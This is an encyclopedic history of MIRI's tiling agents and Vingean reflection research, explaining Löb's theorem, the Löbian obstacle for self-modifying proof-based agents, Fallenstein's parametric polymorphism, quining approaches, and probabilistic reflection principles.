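# The history of the tiling agents and Vingean reflection research program

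## What it means for a reasoning agent to trust its successor

The tiling agents program was a line of mathematical research on artificial intelligence that began around 2011 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, called the Singularity Institute until early 2013. It studied how an AI system that decides what to do by proving theorems could establish that its successor, which also decides by proving theorems, will act well. The successor could be a new system or a rewritten version of the original. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 appears to rule out the natural solution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, publicized the difficulty in a 2011 talk. In 2013 he and Marcello Herreshoff published a paper on it, with some first constructions that get around it. They used the word "tiling" for a design whose agents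 approve successors of the same design, so the pattern can repeat indefinitely, like tiles across a floor.

MIRI expected AI systems to rewrite themselves many times. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own intelligence could set off an "intelligence explosion", with each version better than the last at making the next. In MIRI's interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein, a mathematician, spoke of "billions of rewrites". She said that a risk of failure below one in 100 billion per rewrite would be enough to give the system's goals a 99% chance of surviving them all. Experiments cannot give that assurance, because nobody can simulate in advance what a rewrite will lead to once the system is far more capable.

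Proof looked like the better tool. In his announcement of the paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that a proof is as strong as its axioms, so if the axioms are true, the thousandth proved rewrite adds no new risk. Neither Yudkowsky nor Fallenstein thought a real AI would run on proofs alone. Fallenstein called the proof-based agent a "toy model", and Yudkowsky compared it to a theoretical program that plays perfect chess with infinite computing power. Such a program is far from a working chess computer, but it shows that its designer understands the problem.

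### An agent that acts only on proof

The model agent has a goal, a list of possible actions and a formal system in which it searches for proofs. It takes an action only after proving that the action leads to a good outcome. One of the possible actions is to build a second agent that follows the same rule.

In a small example of the rule, an agent must set a computer's two registers (memory slots that each hold a number) to numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12. The answer is 2 and 6. Writing the wrong numbers does harm but leaving the registers alone does not, so an outcome counts as good if the registers hold the right numbers or if nobody has touched them.

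An agent could solve this puzzle itself in a moment. Suppose, though, that it builds a successor to do the job, as it might with a problem too long for it to work through. The parent then has to approve the successor without knowing which numbers the successor will write, since a parent that had already worked out the answer would have no use for a successor. What it does have is the successor's program. It would like to reason as follows:

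1. My successor writes numbers to the registers only after it has proved that writing them is good.
2. If it never finds such a proof, it leaves the registers alone, and that is harmless.
3. Suppose it does write two numbers, a and b. Then a proof exists that writing a and b is good.
4. Therefore writing a and b is good.
5. So the outcome is good in every case, and I may build this successor.

The parent can establish the first three steps by reading the program, and the fifth follows from the rest, but it lacks step 4, which goes from "my successor proved this action is good" to "this action is good". This step is easy to overlook because the parent routinely acts on proofs of the same kind. When the parent finds a proof itself, however, it has the proof in hand, whereas here it knows only that a proof will exist of some statement about some pair of numbers. To go further, it needs a general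 principle that whatever has a proof is true, and its own rule requires it to prove that principle.

### Formal theories and the soundness schema

A formal theory is a fixed set of axioms with mechanical rules for drawing conclusions. A proof is a list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a computer can check it. Peano arithmetic is the standard theory of the counting numbers. Its axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include the principle of induction, which says that if something holds for zero, and holds for the next number whenever it holds for a given one, then it holds for every number.

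In 1931 Kurt Gödel found a way for such a theory to describe its own proofs. He assigned a code number to every statement and every proof, so that checking a proof becomes a calculation. "Peano arithmetic proves X" then becomes the claim that some number encodes a proof of X, which logicians abbreviate as □X.

An agent that uses a theory T can therefore at least state what step 4 requires, which is □X → X, or "if T proves X, then X". The soundness schema of T is the collection of these statements, one for each sentence X. (Strictly, the parent needs a slightly stronger form that also covers statements with a slot for a number, because it does not know which a and b will come up.) If T already proves X, it trivially also proves "if T proves X, then X", because a conditional with a true conclusion is true. Those instances do not help the parent, which needs the principle for proofs that nobody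 has found yet.

Mathematicians who work in Peano arithmetic generally believe every instance of its soundness schema, but the theory can't prove all of them if it is consistent. In the register example, step 4 has to cover every pair the successor might write, including 3 and 3. So the parent has to prove in T that "if T proves that 3 + 3 = 8, then 3 + 3 = 8". T also proves that 3 + 3 is not 8, so it can prove that it never proves 3 + 3 = 8. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so a theory that doesn't prove some statement is consistent, and T has in effect proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this strength can do that.

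Löb's theorem extends the trouble from plainly false statements like this one to every statement that T does not prove.

### Löb's theorem and its proof

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence that asserts its own provability. Is it provable or not? Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, answered that it is, and obtained the answer from a more general result, which he stated in that form at the suggestion of the journal's referee. The general result is this: **if T proves "if T proves X, then X", then T already proves X.**

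Löb's paper includes an ordinary-language version of the idea behind the proof. Let A be any claim, and consider the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A." Suppose the sentence is true. Then its condition holds, so A is true. We have shown that if the sentence is true, A is true. But that is the sentence itself, so the sentence is true, and A follows. Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* uses "I am Santa Claus" as A.

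In everyday language this is a paradox. A formal theory avoids it because no formula of the theory can define truth for all of the theory's own statements. The theory can define provability, however, and replacing "true" with "provable" turns the argument into a valid proof, as long as the step from "X is provable" to "X" is justified. The soundness schema would justify that step.

The proof uses three facts about provability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives under their modern name, the Löb conditions:

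- If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- T proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B. In other words, T can combine proofs.
- T proves □A → □□A. If something is provable, it is provable that it is provable.

Now let L be the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then X". Gödel's coding guarantees that such a sentence exists, and that T proves L to be equivalent to □L → X. T can then reason:

1. □L → □(□L → X). L implies the statement in brackets, so a proof of L gives a proof of that statement.
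2. □L → (□□L → □X). This applies the second condition to line 1.
3. □L → □□L. This is the third condition.
4. □L → □X. Lines 2 and 3 together give this.
5. □X → X. **This is the assumption of the theorem, one instance of the soundness schema.**
6. □L → X. This follows from lines 4 and 5.
7. L. Line 6 is the very statement to which L is equivalent.
8. □L. T has just proved L, so the first condition applies.
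9. X. This follows from lines 6 and 8.

The first four lines hold for any X. The proof uses soundness only at line 5, after which X follows whether it is true or false. So if T proved its entire soundness schema, it would also prove false statements such as 3 + 3 = 8.

The same derivation works outside arithmetic, for any notion of proof, knowledge or belief that meets the three conditions and allows self-referring sentences. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) applies it to the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model agents, and finds that these logics become inconsistent if they allow such sentences. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid the problem.

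### Why the chain of successors runs out

A parent therefore cannot take step 4 when its successor uses the same theory. Oddly, an agent that finds a proof that writing 2 and 6 is good will write them, but it cannot approve a copy of itself that would write them because of the same proof. MIRI calls this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. Its research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), describes the inference an agent should be able to make about a successor that reasons in a similar way: "my own reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound as well".

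The obvious repair is to add the missing principle to the parent's axioms, but this only lets the parent approve successors that use a weaker theory than its own. Call Peano arithmetic T₀, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the soundness schema for T₀. Anyone who accepts Peano arithmetic has good reason to accept T₁ too. A parent that uses T₁ can complete step 4 for a successor that uses T₀, and so approve it. But the new axioms cover only proofs in T₀. To approve a successor that uses T₁, the parent would need T₂, which adds the soundness schema for T₁, and so on.

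Keeping the extra belief outside the logic does not help. An online essay, *escaping the loebian obstacle*, proposes that an agent should believe, separately from its formal proofs, that its logic is sound. A commenter replied that the logic and the belief together form a new system, which trusts the old one but does not trust itself. The reply looks correct for an agent of the kind described here. If the agent can use the belief to justify actions, the belief works as an axiom, and the agent again cannot trust a successor that holds the same belief.

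An agent can therefore trust only successors that use a strictly weaker theory than its own. An agent that uses T₅ can build one that uses T₄, which can build one that uses T₃. An agent that uses T₀ can approve only successors that use less than Peano arithmetic. Each generation has to rely on weaker mathematics than the last, although the purpose of self-improvement was to make successors more capable.

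A successor at a lower rung can prove less, as Goodstein's theorem shows. The theorem concerns sequences that start with a whole number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. The first step changes every 2 to a 3 and subtracts 1, the next changes every 3 to a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. The numbers usually grow enormous at first, but Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that the sequence always reaches zero. Peano arithmetic (T₀) can prove this for each particular starting number, but it cannot prove the general statement. T₁ can, because it can pass from "T₀ proves every case" to "every case is true". If an agent at T₁ built a successor at T₀, the successor could never prove Goodstein's theorem.

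Starting the first agent with a stronger theory delays the descent but does not prevent it. Starting at T₁₀₀ allows a hundred generations before the chain reaches Peano arithmetic. An agent could instead start with the theory that combines the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, usually written T_ω. This theory contains the soundness schema for every finitely numbered theory, so the agent can approve a successor that uses any of them, even T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀. It cannot approve a successor that uses T_ω, because Löb's theorem applies to T_ω as well. The first successor must therefore use one of the finitely numbered theories, and the descent continues from there as before.

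There are also theories above T_ω. Logicians label them with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity to ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually ω + ω and beyond. Any decreasing sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps. A stronger starting theory therefore gives a longer chain, and may leave its length open until an agent picks the next level, but no starting theory in this hierarchy gives an endless chain. A designer who expected a billion rewrites could start the first agent at level one billion. Each rewrite would use up a level even if it only corrected a slip in the code, and at the lowest level the agent could no longer approve even a correction that left its mathematics unchanged.

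## How the problem was first stated, 2001–2012

Yudkowsky wrote about self-improving AI several years before he connected it with Löb's theorem. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he used "Friendly AI" for systems that make real-world plans and benefit people rather than harm them, and he required the systems to stay that way however much they improved. He therefore ruled out safeguards that relied on the AI's limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such safeguards would fail in the long run.

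Freezing the original design would not solve the problem either. Yudkowsky imagined a later researcher writing a better document, "Creating Friendlier AI", based on a different philosophy. A truly perfect Friendly AI, he wrote, would be smart enough to redesign itself along those lines. Edge's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, an undated biographical note, describes his aim more mathematically, as a "reflective decision theory". A decision theory is a rule for choosing among actions. A reflective one would also cover an agent's choices about its own rule, so it could describe agents that keep stable preferences while rewriting their source code.

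### The Gödel machine and the exchange of 2004

By 2004 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had produced a mathematical design for an agent that rewrites itself, which he called the Gödel machine. It starts with an ordinary program that chooses its actions, while a second program searches for a proof that some rewrite would bring more utility (a numerical score for how well an outcome meets the machine's goals) than leaving the code alone. When the search finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which can change any part of the machine, including the proof searcher.

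Schmidhuber (2005) proved that such rewrites are globally optimal, within the limits that Gödel found on what a theory can prove. They are optimal because a machine that leaves its code alone can keep searching, so a rewrite has to be better than anything further search might find. Schmidhuber wrote that the limits on proof "should not worry us", since humans cannot do much either when no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists. Schmidhuber (2009) again presented the machine as able to rewrite itself in any computable way. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, MIRI researchers Fallenstein and Soares (2014) later called the architecture of their own proof-based agents "very similar" to that of Schmidhuber's machine.

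Yudkowsky worried about the limits and raised them in October 2004 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. He argued that a Gödel machine must prove that whatever a new proof verifier accepts is true before switching to it, and that Löb's theorem is an obstacle to such a proof. The core of the problem was therefore public seven years before the talk that made it widely known.

Michael Roy Ames (2004) replied on the list that people get by because they accept a reasonable level of doubt. A designer could also set an arbitrarily small level of doubt for an AI and have it check its conclusions against the real world. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought the machine needed to prove only that if the new verifier accepts P, then either P is true or the old verifier would have accepted it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, simplified this further. The point of a new prover is to be faster, so the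 machine need only show that the new prover proves exactly what the old one does. It can show this without proving that either prover is sound.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, answered that doing the same thing faster is not always an improvement. If the machine's initial program keeps pressing a button that gives it the equivalent of a nasty electric shock, doubling its speed only doubles the rate of shocks. Since a Gödel machine changes its code only after proving that the change raises utility, it would first have to assume that its present system works, and that assumption makes Löb's theorem an obstacle again.

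He sketched a patch in which the machine could adopt a new verifier after proving only that it accepts nothing the old one would reject. The machine would still judge all other rewrites by their utility. The patch required a fixed boundary around the verifier that the machine could never rewrite, so the machine would no longer be fully self-modifying. It also could never revise its mathematics, whereas Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could weigh classical mathematics against intuitionistic mathematics, which rejects some classical forms of proof.

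Wei Dai thought that well-chosen axioms could achieve the same result without a boundary, if the only way to prove from them that a new verifier raises utility was to prove that it accepts the same proofs faster. Yudkowsky asked which axioms would achieve that. Many useful shortcuts work only some of the time, so the machine would have to prove that a shortcut is *probably* useful, and he knew of no formal system for doing so. Wei Dai granted that his system would miss many improvements and could not repair a carelessly defined utility function.

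### The talk of 2011

By 2008 Yudkowsky was studying Löb's theorem with Marcello Herreshoff. That year he posted *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, a picture proof the two had drawn together, and remarked in parentheses that an inability to trust a proof system just like one's own "may be an issue for self-modifying AIs". Remarks from 2012 show that by then they had also considered programs that recognize their own copies and asked whether treating mathematical claims as uncertain would help, but neither approach gave them a solution.

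In late 2011 Yudkowsky presented the problem to a larger audience at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's conference. His talk listed open problems in Friendly AI. The first was how, given Löb's theorem, an AI can replace itself with a better one that believes in as much mathematics as the original. Others included a theory of logical uncertainty (uncertainty about mathematical facts) for agents with limited time, and a way to derive a utility function from a detailed model of how a person decides. Yudkowsky also ruled out the descending chain of theories as a solution, however high the chain starts.

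The post *AI reflection problem* soon restated the question on LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded. Its author had tried several times to write up a solution, found it "badly wrong each time" and posted a summary instead. The author wondered whether the soundness schema makes an AI trust itself too much, so that it may derive a statement merely because deriving it would make it derivable. Löb's proof works in roughly this way.

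Readers of the post found the 2004 exchange, and some thought that Wei Dai had already solved the problem. One commenter explained more exactly why he had not. An AI that judged its actions on the assumption that it is consistent could use Wei Dai's test to approve a new theorem prover. But it could not approve a copy of the decision rule that makes this assumption, because it cannot prove that an action that is good if the AI is consistent is also good without that assumption.

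Another commenter asked whether a Gödel machine would ever rewrite itself. The first rewrite has to beat everything the machine might find later, so it must be an almost immediate jump to the best strategy. In a simple world, such as one where pressing a lever gives the maximum reward, the machine can prove that it should become a program that always presses the lever. In a harder world, the best strategy may be uncomputable, or the machine's axioms may be too weak to prove that it is best, and the commenter saw no reason why the search should ever end.

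The same commenter proposed leaving the proof-searching part of the machine fixed and letting it rewrite only the part that acts on the world. Löb's theorem would then not stop the fixed part from speeding up the acting part. But the acting part might damage or alter the hardware that the proof searcher runs on. Once the proof searcher has to take that into account, it is reasoning about changes to itself again.

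Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, included the problem in *So You Want to Save the World*, a list of research questions. A reader of the list asked Yudkowsky whether he knew how to avoid the problem posed by Löb's theorem, and he answered "Not yet." Someone else suggested using very large infinite numbers to extend the hierarchy of theories, so that an agent would not lose a level each time it rewrote itself. A commenter replied that every way he could think of to implement this in a finite program amounted to adding more levels.

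### Professor Quirrell's game

In August 2012 Benja Fallenstein proposed a way for an agent to approve its own copy. Fallenstein (2012), in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, tested the idea on a game against Professor Quirrell, a character from the Harry Potter books. The player starts with a score of one. In each round Quirrell moves first, by choosing a computer program and showing the player its source code. The player then has three options:

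- Take the winnings, which ends the game.
- Double down, which doubles the score and starts another round.
- Self-destruct, which ends the game and loses the score.

A player who doubles down must let the program that Quirrell has just shown make the choice in the next round. Quirrell then shows that program another one, which takes over in turn if the first program also doubles down.

Quirrell will bring about self-destruction if he can. A safe program therefore must not self-destruct, accept any program that self-destructs, accept any program that accepts such a program, and so on without end. The game models the part of the problem that concerned Fallenstein, whether a rewrite could destroy the AI's values. It leaves out how to judge which of two safe rewrites would do more good.

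Let AI(n) be a player that uses the theory Tₙ from the hierarchy above Peano arithmetic. The player looks through a very large but fixed number of Tₙ's theorems. If it finds a theorem that the program on offer is safe, it doubles down. Otherwise, it takes its winnings.

When Quirrell shows AI(7) the program AI(6), AI(7) doubles down. It can prove in T₇ that AI(6) accepts only programs that T₆ proves safe, and by the axioms of T₇, whatever T₆ proves is true. AI(6) therefore accepts only safe programs, and since it never self-destructs, it is safe. When Quirrell shows AI(7) a copy of itself, AI(7) cannot use this argument because of the Löbian obstacle, so it takes its winnings. AI(0), in Fallenstein's words, "has run out of math to believe in", so the doubling stops soon after it reaches AI(0), even if Quirrell presents the players in decreasing order.

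### Trust for an unspecified number of steps

In Fallenstein's solution, the player proves something weaker than permanent safety. A program is safe for n steps if Quirrell cannot bring about self-destruction within n rounds of the program taking control. Fallenstein adds a constant, K, to the language of Peano arithmetic, which stands for some whole number that the axioms never specify. The theory PA_K consists of Peano arithmetic and the soundness schema for T_K, the theory at level K of the hierarchy. The player AI_K doubles down on a program if it finds a proof in PA_K that the program is safe for K steps.

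Suppose Quirrell shows AI_K a copy of itself. It can reason in PA_K as follows:

1. My copy doubles down on a program only if PA_K proves that the program is safe for K steps.
2. Any such program really is safe for K − 1 steps.
3. My copy never self-destructs, so its own round is harmless.
4. If it hands over control, the next program is safe for the remaining K − 1 rounds.
5. So my copy is safe for K steps, and I may double down.

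The second step expresses the agent's trust in its own theory. A proof in PA_K cannot depend on which number K is, so anyone may write a particular number n in place of K throughout. The result is a valid proof in Tₙ₊₁. With K − 1 in place of K, it becomes a proof in T_K that the program is safe for K − 1 steps, and PA_K trusts T_K. (If K is zero there is nothing to prove, because no program can self-destruct in zero rounds.)

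PA_K can therefore prove only that whatever it proves about K holds for K − 1. This is enough in the game, because the copy's own round accounts for the missing step. The copy starts again with the same K and the same theory, so successors do not have to use weaker and weaker mathematics. An observer outside the game can also see that relying on these proofs is justified. Since K can be any number, a program that AI_K accepts is safe for any number of steps, and so is safe indefinitely.

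The argument does not depend on how many theorems the copy searches, so AI_K will also accept a version of itself that searches far more. A parent can therefore approve a successor with more computing power.

Fallenstein suggested the name "parametric polymorphism trick". In many programming languages, every function has a type that specifies what kind of input it takes. A function that takes only numbers cannot take itself as input. A *polymorphic* function works for any type, so the function that returns its input unchanged can be applied to itself, with one copy of the definition working at a higher type than the other. Similarly, the single text of PA_K can stand for a theory at any level of the hierarchy, so a theory can refer to the same text interpreted one level down.

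A reader soon found a mistake in the proof of step 2. PA_K trusts T_K through a separate axiom for each sentence. But "this program is safe for K − 1 steps" becomes a different sentence for each value of K, and no single axiom covers them all. Fallenstein conceded the point, put a warning at the top of the post and published a second attempt, *How to cheat Löb's Theorem*, on August 22, 2012. The proof can be repaired by extending the axioms, here and throughout the hierarchy, to statements with a variable for a number, because K − 1 can then be substituted for the variable. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 version, step 2 is itself an axiom.

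Another drawback of the trick is that PA_K proves only what T₁ proves about ordinary arithmetic, which Fallenstein called "rather weak". She suggested adding the axioms K > 1, K > 2, K > 3 and so on, which would let the theory prove anything that any Tₙ proves. The reader who had found the mistake suspected that the enlarged theory was contradictory. Fallenstein disagreed, but she added a second warning to the post, saying she was not sure that the method would carry over from the game to an agent that maximizes expected utility, meaning the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

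### Programs that recognize themselves

A program can also win Quirrell's game by recognizing its own source code, without trusting any theory in general. Fallenstein and the commenters called this approach quining, after quines, which are programs that can print their own source code. Its simplest form is of little use, because a player that accepts only exact copies of itself would reject any improved version.

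Wei Dai proposed a more flexible version in the comments. His player accepts a program after proving that it never self-destructs and that it doubles down only where the player itself would. This resembles his 2004 suggestion, because the player compares its successor with itself and need not prove that its own theory is sound. It accepts faster or smaller versions of its own program, and even versions that use a higher level of the hierarchy, so a program using level 3 can accept one using level 4. Wei Dai agreed, though, that this was perhaps an "illusion of self-improvement", because the program contains a fixed ceiling from the start. Fallenstein thought the rule was severely restrictive, because a successor meant to be better than its parent could do only what the parent would do.

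Yudkowsky objected that quining makes an agent treat "modify self" differently from every other action. The agent applies the copy test when it rewrites its own code, and judges every other action by its expected consequences. If it built a copy of itself out of transistors elsewhere in the world, the copy would reason exactly as the agent does, but the agent would not trust it, because building it counts as an ordinary action. The agent would draw an arbitrary line between itself and its surroundings, much like the fixed boundary in Yudkowsky's 2004 patch. He added that quining might still be worth exploring.

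Wei Dai answered with updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses a policy, a rule that fixes an action for every input it might receive. When the agent evaluates a policy, it assumes that every copy of its program follows that policy, wherever the copy runs, so it does not need to prove separately that a copy will behave well. One reply was that an agent would have to know exactly what its successor will do in every relevant situation, so the successor could not be smarter than the agent.

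A commenter disputed this with a variant of the game in which Quirrell encrypts each new program. Each round, the key takes longer to compute and the program in control gets correspondingly more time. The first program doesn't have time to work out what most of its successors will do, but it can still approve them because they run the same code as itself. The example shows that a quining agent need not foresee its successors' actions, but it does not help with a successor that reasons better than its parent and reaches different decisions.

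### Whether the problem belonged to logical uncertainty

Wei Dai accepted that an AI should do the right thing without a special rule for rewriting itself. He thought that UDT might already achieve this once someone solved logical uncertainty. His example was an AI deciding whether to look for a fast method of solving 3-SAT. Such a method exists only if P equals NP, which is an open question, so the AI cannot wait for a proof and has to estimate how likely one is to exist. He argued that an AI that can do this could also weigh the power of a new proof system against the risk that it is unsound. He asked whether the reflection problem was anything more than a special case of logical uncertainty.

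Yudkowsky could not see how calling a result "uncertain" would remove the difficulty, and asked for a concrete picture. Wei Dai had none, but suggested that a system that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements might not face an equivalent of Löb's theorem. One participant recalled Yudkowsky saying after his 2011 talk that he and Herreshoff had looked for a solution along those lines and not found one. In 2004 Ames had recommended tolerating some doubt, but in 2012 nobody in the discussion could say how a machine should reason with doubts about mathematics.

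Fallenstein expected that any definite theory of logical uncertainty would run into another form of the same trouble with self-reference. She preferred to work on proof-based agents first because she had some grasp of how to think about them. Wei Dai would have started with logical uncertainty if safety had not been a concern. He feared that a good theory of it would help anyone build a powerful AI, whereas the reflection problem seemed to matter mainly to people trying to build a Friendly one.

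## The workshops of 2012–2013 and probabilistic self-reference

In November 2012, three months after the discussion of Quirrell's game, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley proposed a way for a reasoner to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradicting itself. Wei Dai had suggested that this kind of system might escape Löb's theorem.

### Research by workshop

Christiano brought his idea to a week-long workshop in Berkeley with Yudkowsky and two Google employees, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, recalled that the four spent the week proving that one version of the idea after another could not work or would not yield a self-modifying AI. A day after the workshop was supposed to end, they had a version that looked as if it might work. Yudkowsky thought they would have stopped at a batch of impossibility results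 if they had not been trying to build a self-modifying agent. They kept looking because they thought a rational agent ought to be able to reflect on itself somehow.

MIRI then made workshops its main way of doing research. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, a transcript from October 2013, Yudkowsky said the institute used them to gather people to work on the theory. Luke Muehlhauser said he had switched from strategy research to technical research at the start of the year, partly because he expected nobody else to do the technical work. Technical problems also attracted stronger thinkers and more interest from universities. By then, other organizations had taken over the community-building and rationality training that had occupied MIRI for much of its history.

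The second workshop began on April 3, 2013, and lasted three weeks. MIRI planned for the original four to work with eight newcomers until April 11 and then continue without them (MIRI 2013). The newcomers were Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey of Oxford, Patrick LaVictoire of the University of Wisconsin, Jacob Steinhardt and Jessica Taylor of Stanford, and Andrew Critch and Qiaochu Yuan of UC Berkeley.

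According to MIRI's *Research Workshops*, the April group improved Christiano's result and Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, and extended LaVictoire's earlier work on programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. Löb's theorem helps here, because it implies that both programs will cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used both workshops to refine their paper on tiling agents.

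Four more workshops followed in 2013. Writing up the results took much longer than finding them, so participants at the December workshop set aside time to write quick drafts. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* lists seven of them.

### Tarski's theorem

Christiano's idea concerns Alfred Tarski's proof, published in 1936, that a language able to describe its own sentences cannot define which of them are true. If it could, Gödel's coding would provide a sentence G equivalent to "G is not true". G would then be true exactly when it is not true, a contradiction known as the liar paradox.

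Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász wrote up their result as *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). The excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) starts from the usual responses to Tarski. Most logicians define truth for one language in a richer language, which leads to a hierarchy much like the hierarchy of theories T₀, T₁, T₂. Others accept that some sentences are neither true nor false, but this leaves many interesting sentences undefined along with the paradoxes, and there is no way within the language to test which sentences are undefined.

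The four instead proposed giving the language a symbol for its own probabilities. A sentence that would otherwise be undefined gets a probability between 0 and 1, which carries more information.

These probabilities must be coherent, which means they come from spreading a total weight of 1 over all the ways of labeling every sentence true or false that are consistent with the axioms. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the labelings in which it is true. Theorems therefore get probability 1, contradictions get 0, and the probability of A equals the probability of "A and B" plus that of "A and not B".

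### The reflection principle

Let p(A) be the probability the system gives to sentence A, and let P be the symbol for p in the system's own language. A coherent assignment can still be badly wrong about its own probabilities. For example, it could give probability 1 to both A and the sentence "P(A) = 0".

A system cannot have exact self-knowledge, in the sense that p(A) lies between a and b if and only if the system is certain that P(A) does. Soares's *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth* explains why, using a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If p(G) is below 1, the system is certain that P(G) is below 1, which is equivalent to G, so p(G) is 1. If p(G) is 1, the system is certain that P(G) is below 1, and since its certainties about itself are supposed to be correct, p(G) is below 1.

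The paper keeps only one direction of the requirement. For every sentence A and all fractions a and b:

**If a < p(A) < b, then p(a < P(A) < b) = 1.**

The system is thus certain of every true statement that places one of its probabilities strictly between two fractions. The principle also has a consequence in the other direction:

**If p(a ≤ P(A) ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ p(A) ≤ b.**

To see why, suppose that p(A) is above b. The system then assigns probability 1 to P(A) being above b, so it assigns probability 0 to P(A) being between a and b. The same argument works if p(A) is below a.

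The two statements differ in whether they include the end points, which reflects a limit on the system's self-knowledge. It can determine its own probabilities to any desired precision, but it may be unable to tell whether a value lies exactly on a boundary. In the discussion of the draft, one author called this a modest limitation, since programmers do not rely on exact comparisons of decimal numbers either.

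### A sentence about its own probability

Yudkowsky's example is the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The principle leaves the system only one possible probability for it:

- At 40%, the system would be certain that its probability is above 30%. It would then be certain that the sentence is false and have to give it 0%.
- At 20%, it would be certain that its probability is below 30%. It would then be certain that the sentence is true and have to give it 100%.
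- At exactly 30%, neither argument applies, because 30% is neither above nor below 30%.

The sentence is true only if the system gives it a probability under 30%. If the system knew that this probability was exactly 30%, it would know that the sentence was false, and the probability would drop to 0%. It therefore cannot know this. It is certain that the probability is over 29.99% and under 30.001%, and equally certain of any narrower range around 30%. Within these ranges, it gives a 30% chance to the probability being slightly under 30%, and a 70% chance to it being 30% or slightly over. This makes 30% the correct probability for the sentence.

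### Why such an assignment exists

The principle might still have led to a contradiction in some less obvious case, but the paper rules this out using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem.

Each coherent assignment q has a corresponding list of all the true statements, written with the symbol P, that place one of q's probabilities strictly between two fractions. Let F(q) be the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every statement on the list. The members of F(q) describe q accurately, but they may differ from q. The principle holds for an assignment that belongs to its own set, because that assignment describes itself accurately.

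Kakutani's theorem guarantees such an assignment if F meets a few conditions:

1. F(q) is never empty. The original axioms do not mention P, so P can stand for the probabilities of any q.
2. A mixture of two members of F(q) is also a member, because if both are certain of the list, so is any average of them.
3. Limits behave well. If a sequence of assignments approaches q, and members of their sets approach some assignment r, then r belongs to F(q).

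The third condition depends on leaving out the end points. If one of q's probabilities lies strictly between a and b, the same is true of every assignment close enough to q. From some point in the sequence on, the members of these assignments' sets therefore give probability 1 to this statement, and so does r. The argument would fail for statements that give an exact probability, because a sequence can approach 30% without ever reaching it.

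The proof shows that a suitable assignment exists but gives no way to compute one. The logical inductors of 2016 provided a computable system with similar self-knowledge. A reader found that the draft stated its main theorem only for sentences without the symbol P, which made the theorem trivial. The proof covered all sentences, and the authors corrected the statement.

In March 2013, MIRI also announced a probabilistic set theory in which every property defines a set. Ordinary set theory cannot allow this because of Russell's paradox: the set of all sets that do not contain themselves would contain itself if and only if it did not. In a probabilistic theory, the statement that this set contains itself could have probability one half. Yudkowsky was more cautious, warning that this part "could easily not work out at all".

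The philosopher Catrin Campbell-Moore, who attended the November 2013 workshop, developed a different treatment in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*. The paper extends the idea that some sentences are neither true nor false by giving some sentences only a range of probabilities, which for some of them is the full range from 0 to 1.

### Whether Löb's theorem still applied

The result drew attention outside MIRI. The mathematician John Baez wrote about it, and Christiano presented it at Harvard in October 2013, as MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) records. Steinhardt, however, thought MIRI had oversold the result's relevance to AI.

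The hope for self-trust came from the principle's second form, which goes from what the system believes about its own probabilities to what they actually are, much as the soundness schema goes from what a theory proves to what is true. When MIRI first announced the result, it suggested that a similar approach might work around Löb's theorem, but nobody had yet explored this.

In April 2013, Armstrong argued that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoners. The probabilistic version of the theorem's proof loses a little precision at the third Löb condition (whatever is provable is provably provable). If A has a probability of at least 99%, the system can be certain only that A's probability is above some slightly lower number.

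This small loss stops the proof. Let L be the sentence "if L has a probability of at least 99%, then X". The argument now establishes only something like "if L has a probability of at least 99.1%, then X". This is not quite L, so the system cannot conclude L and derive X. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* reaches the same diagnosis using a related sentence. The system can derive what that sentence asserts, but it would need infinite precision to recognize that it has done so.

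Armstrong also gave a counterexample. A probabilistic system can prove that 3 + 3 is not 8. If it can also prove that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that it gives "3 + 3 = 8" a probability below 1%. It can therefore prove "if I give 3 + 3 = 8 a probability of at least 99%, then 3 + 3 = 8", because it can prove that the condition is false. A consistent theory like Peano arithmetic cannot prove the corresponding statement about its own proofs. Armstrong concluded that identical probabilistic systems could trust each other to within an arbitrarily small margin.

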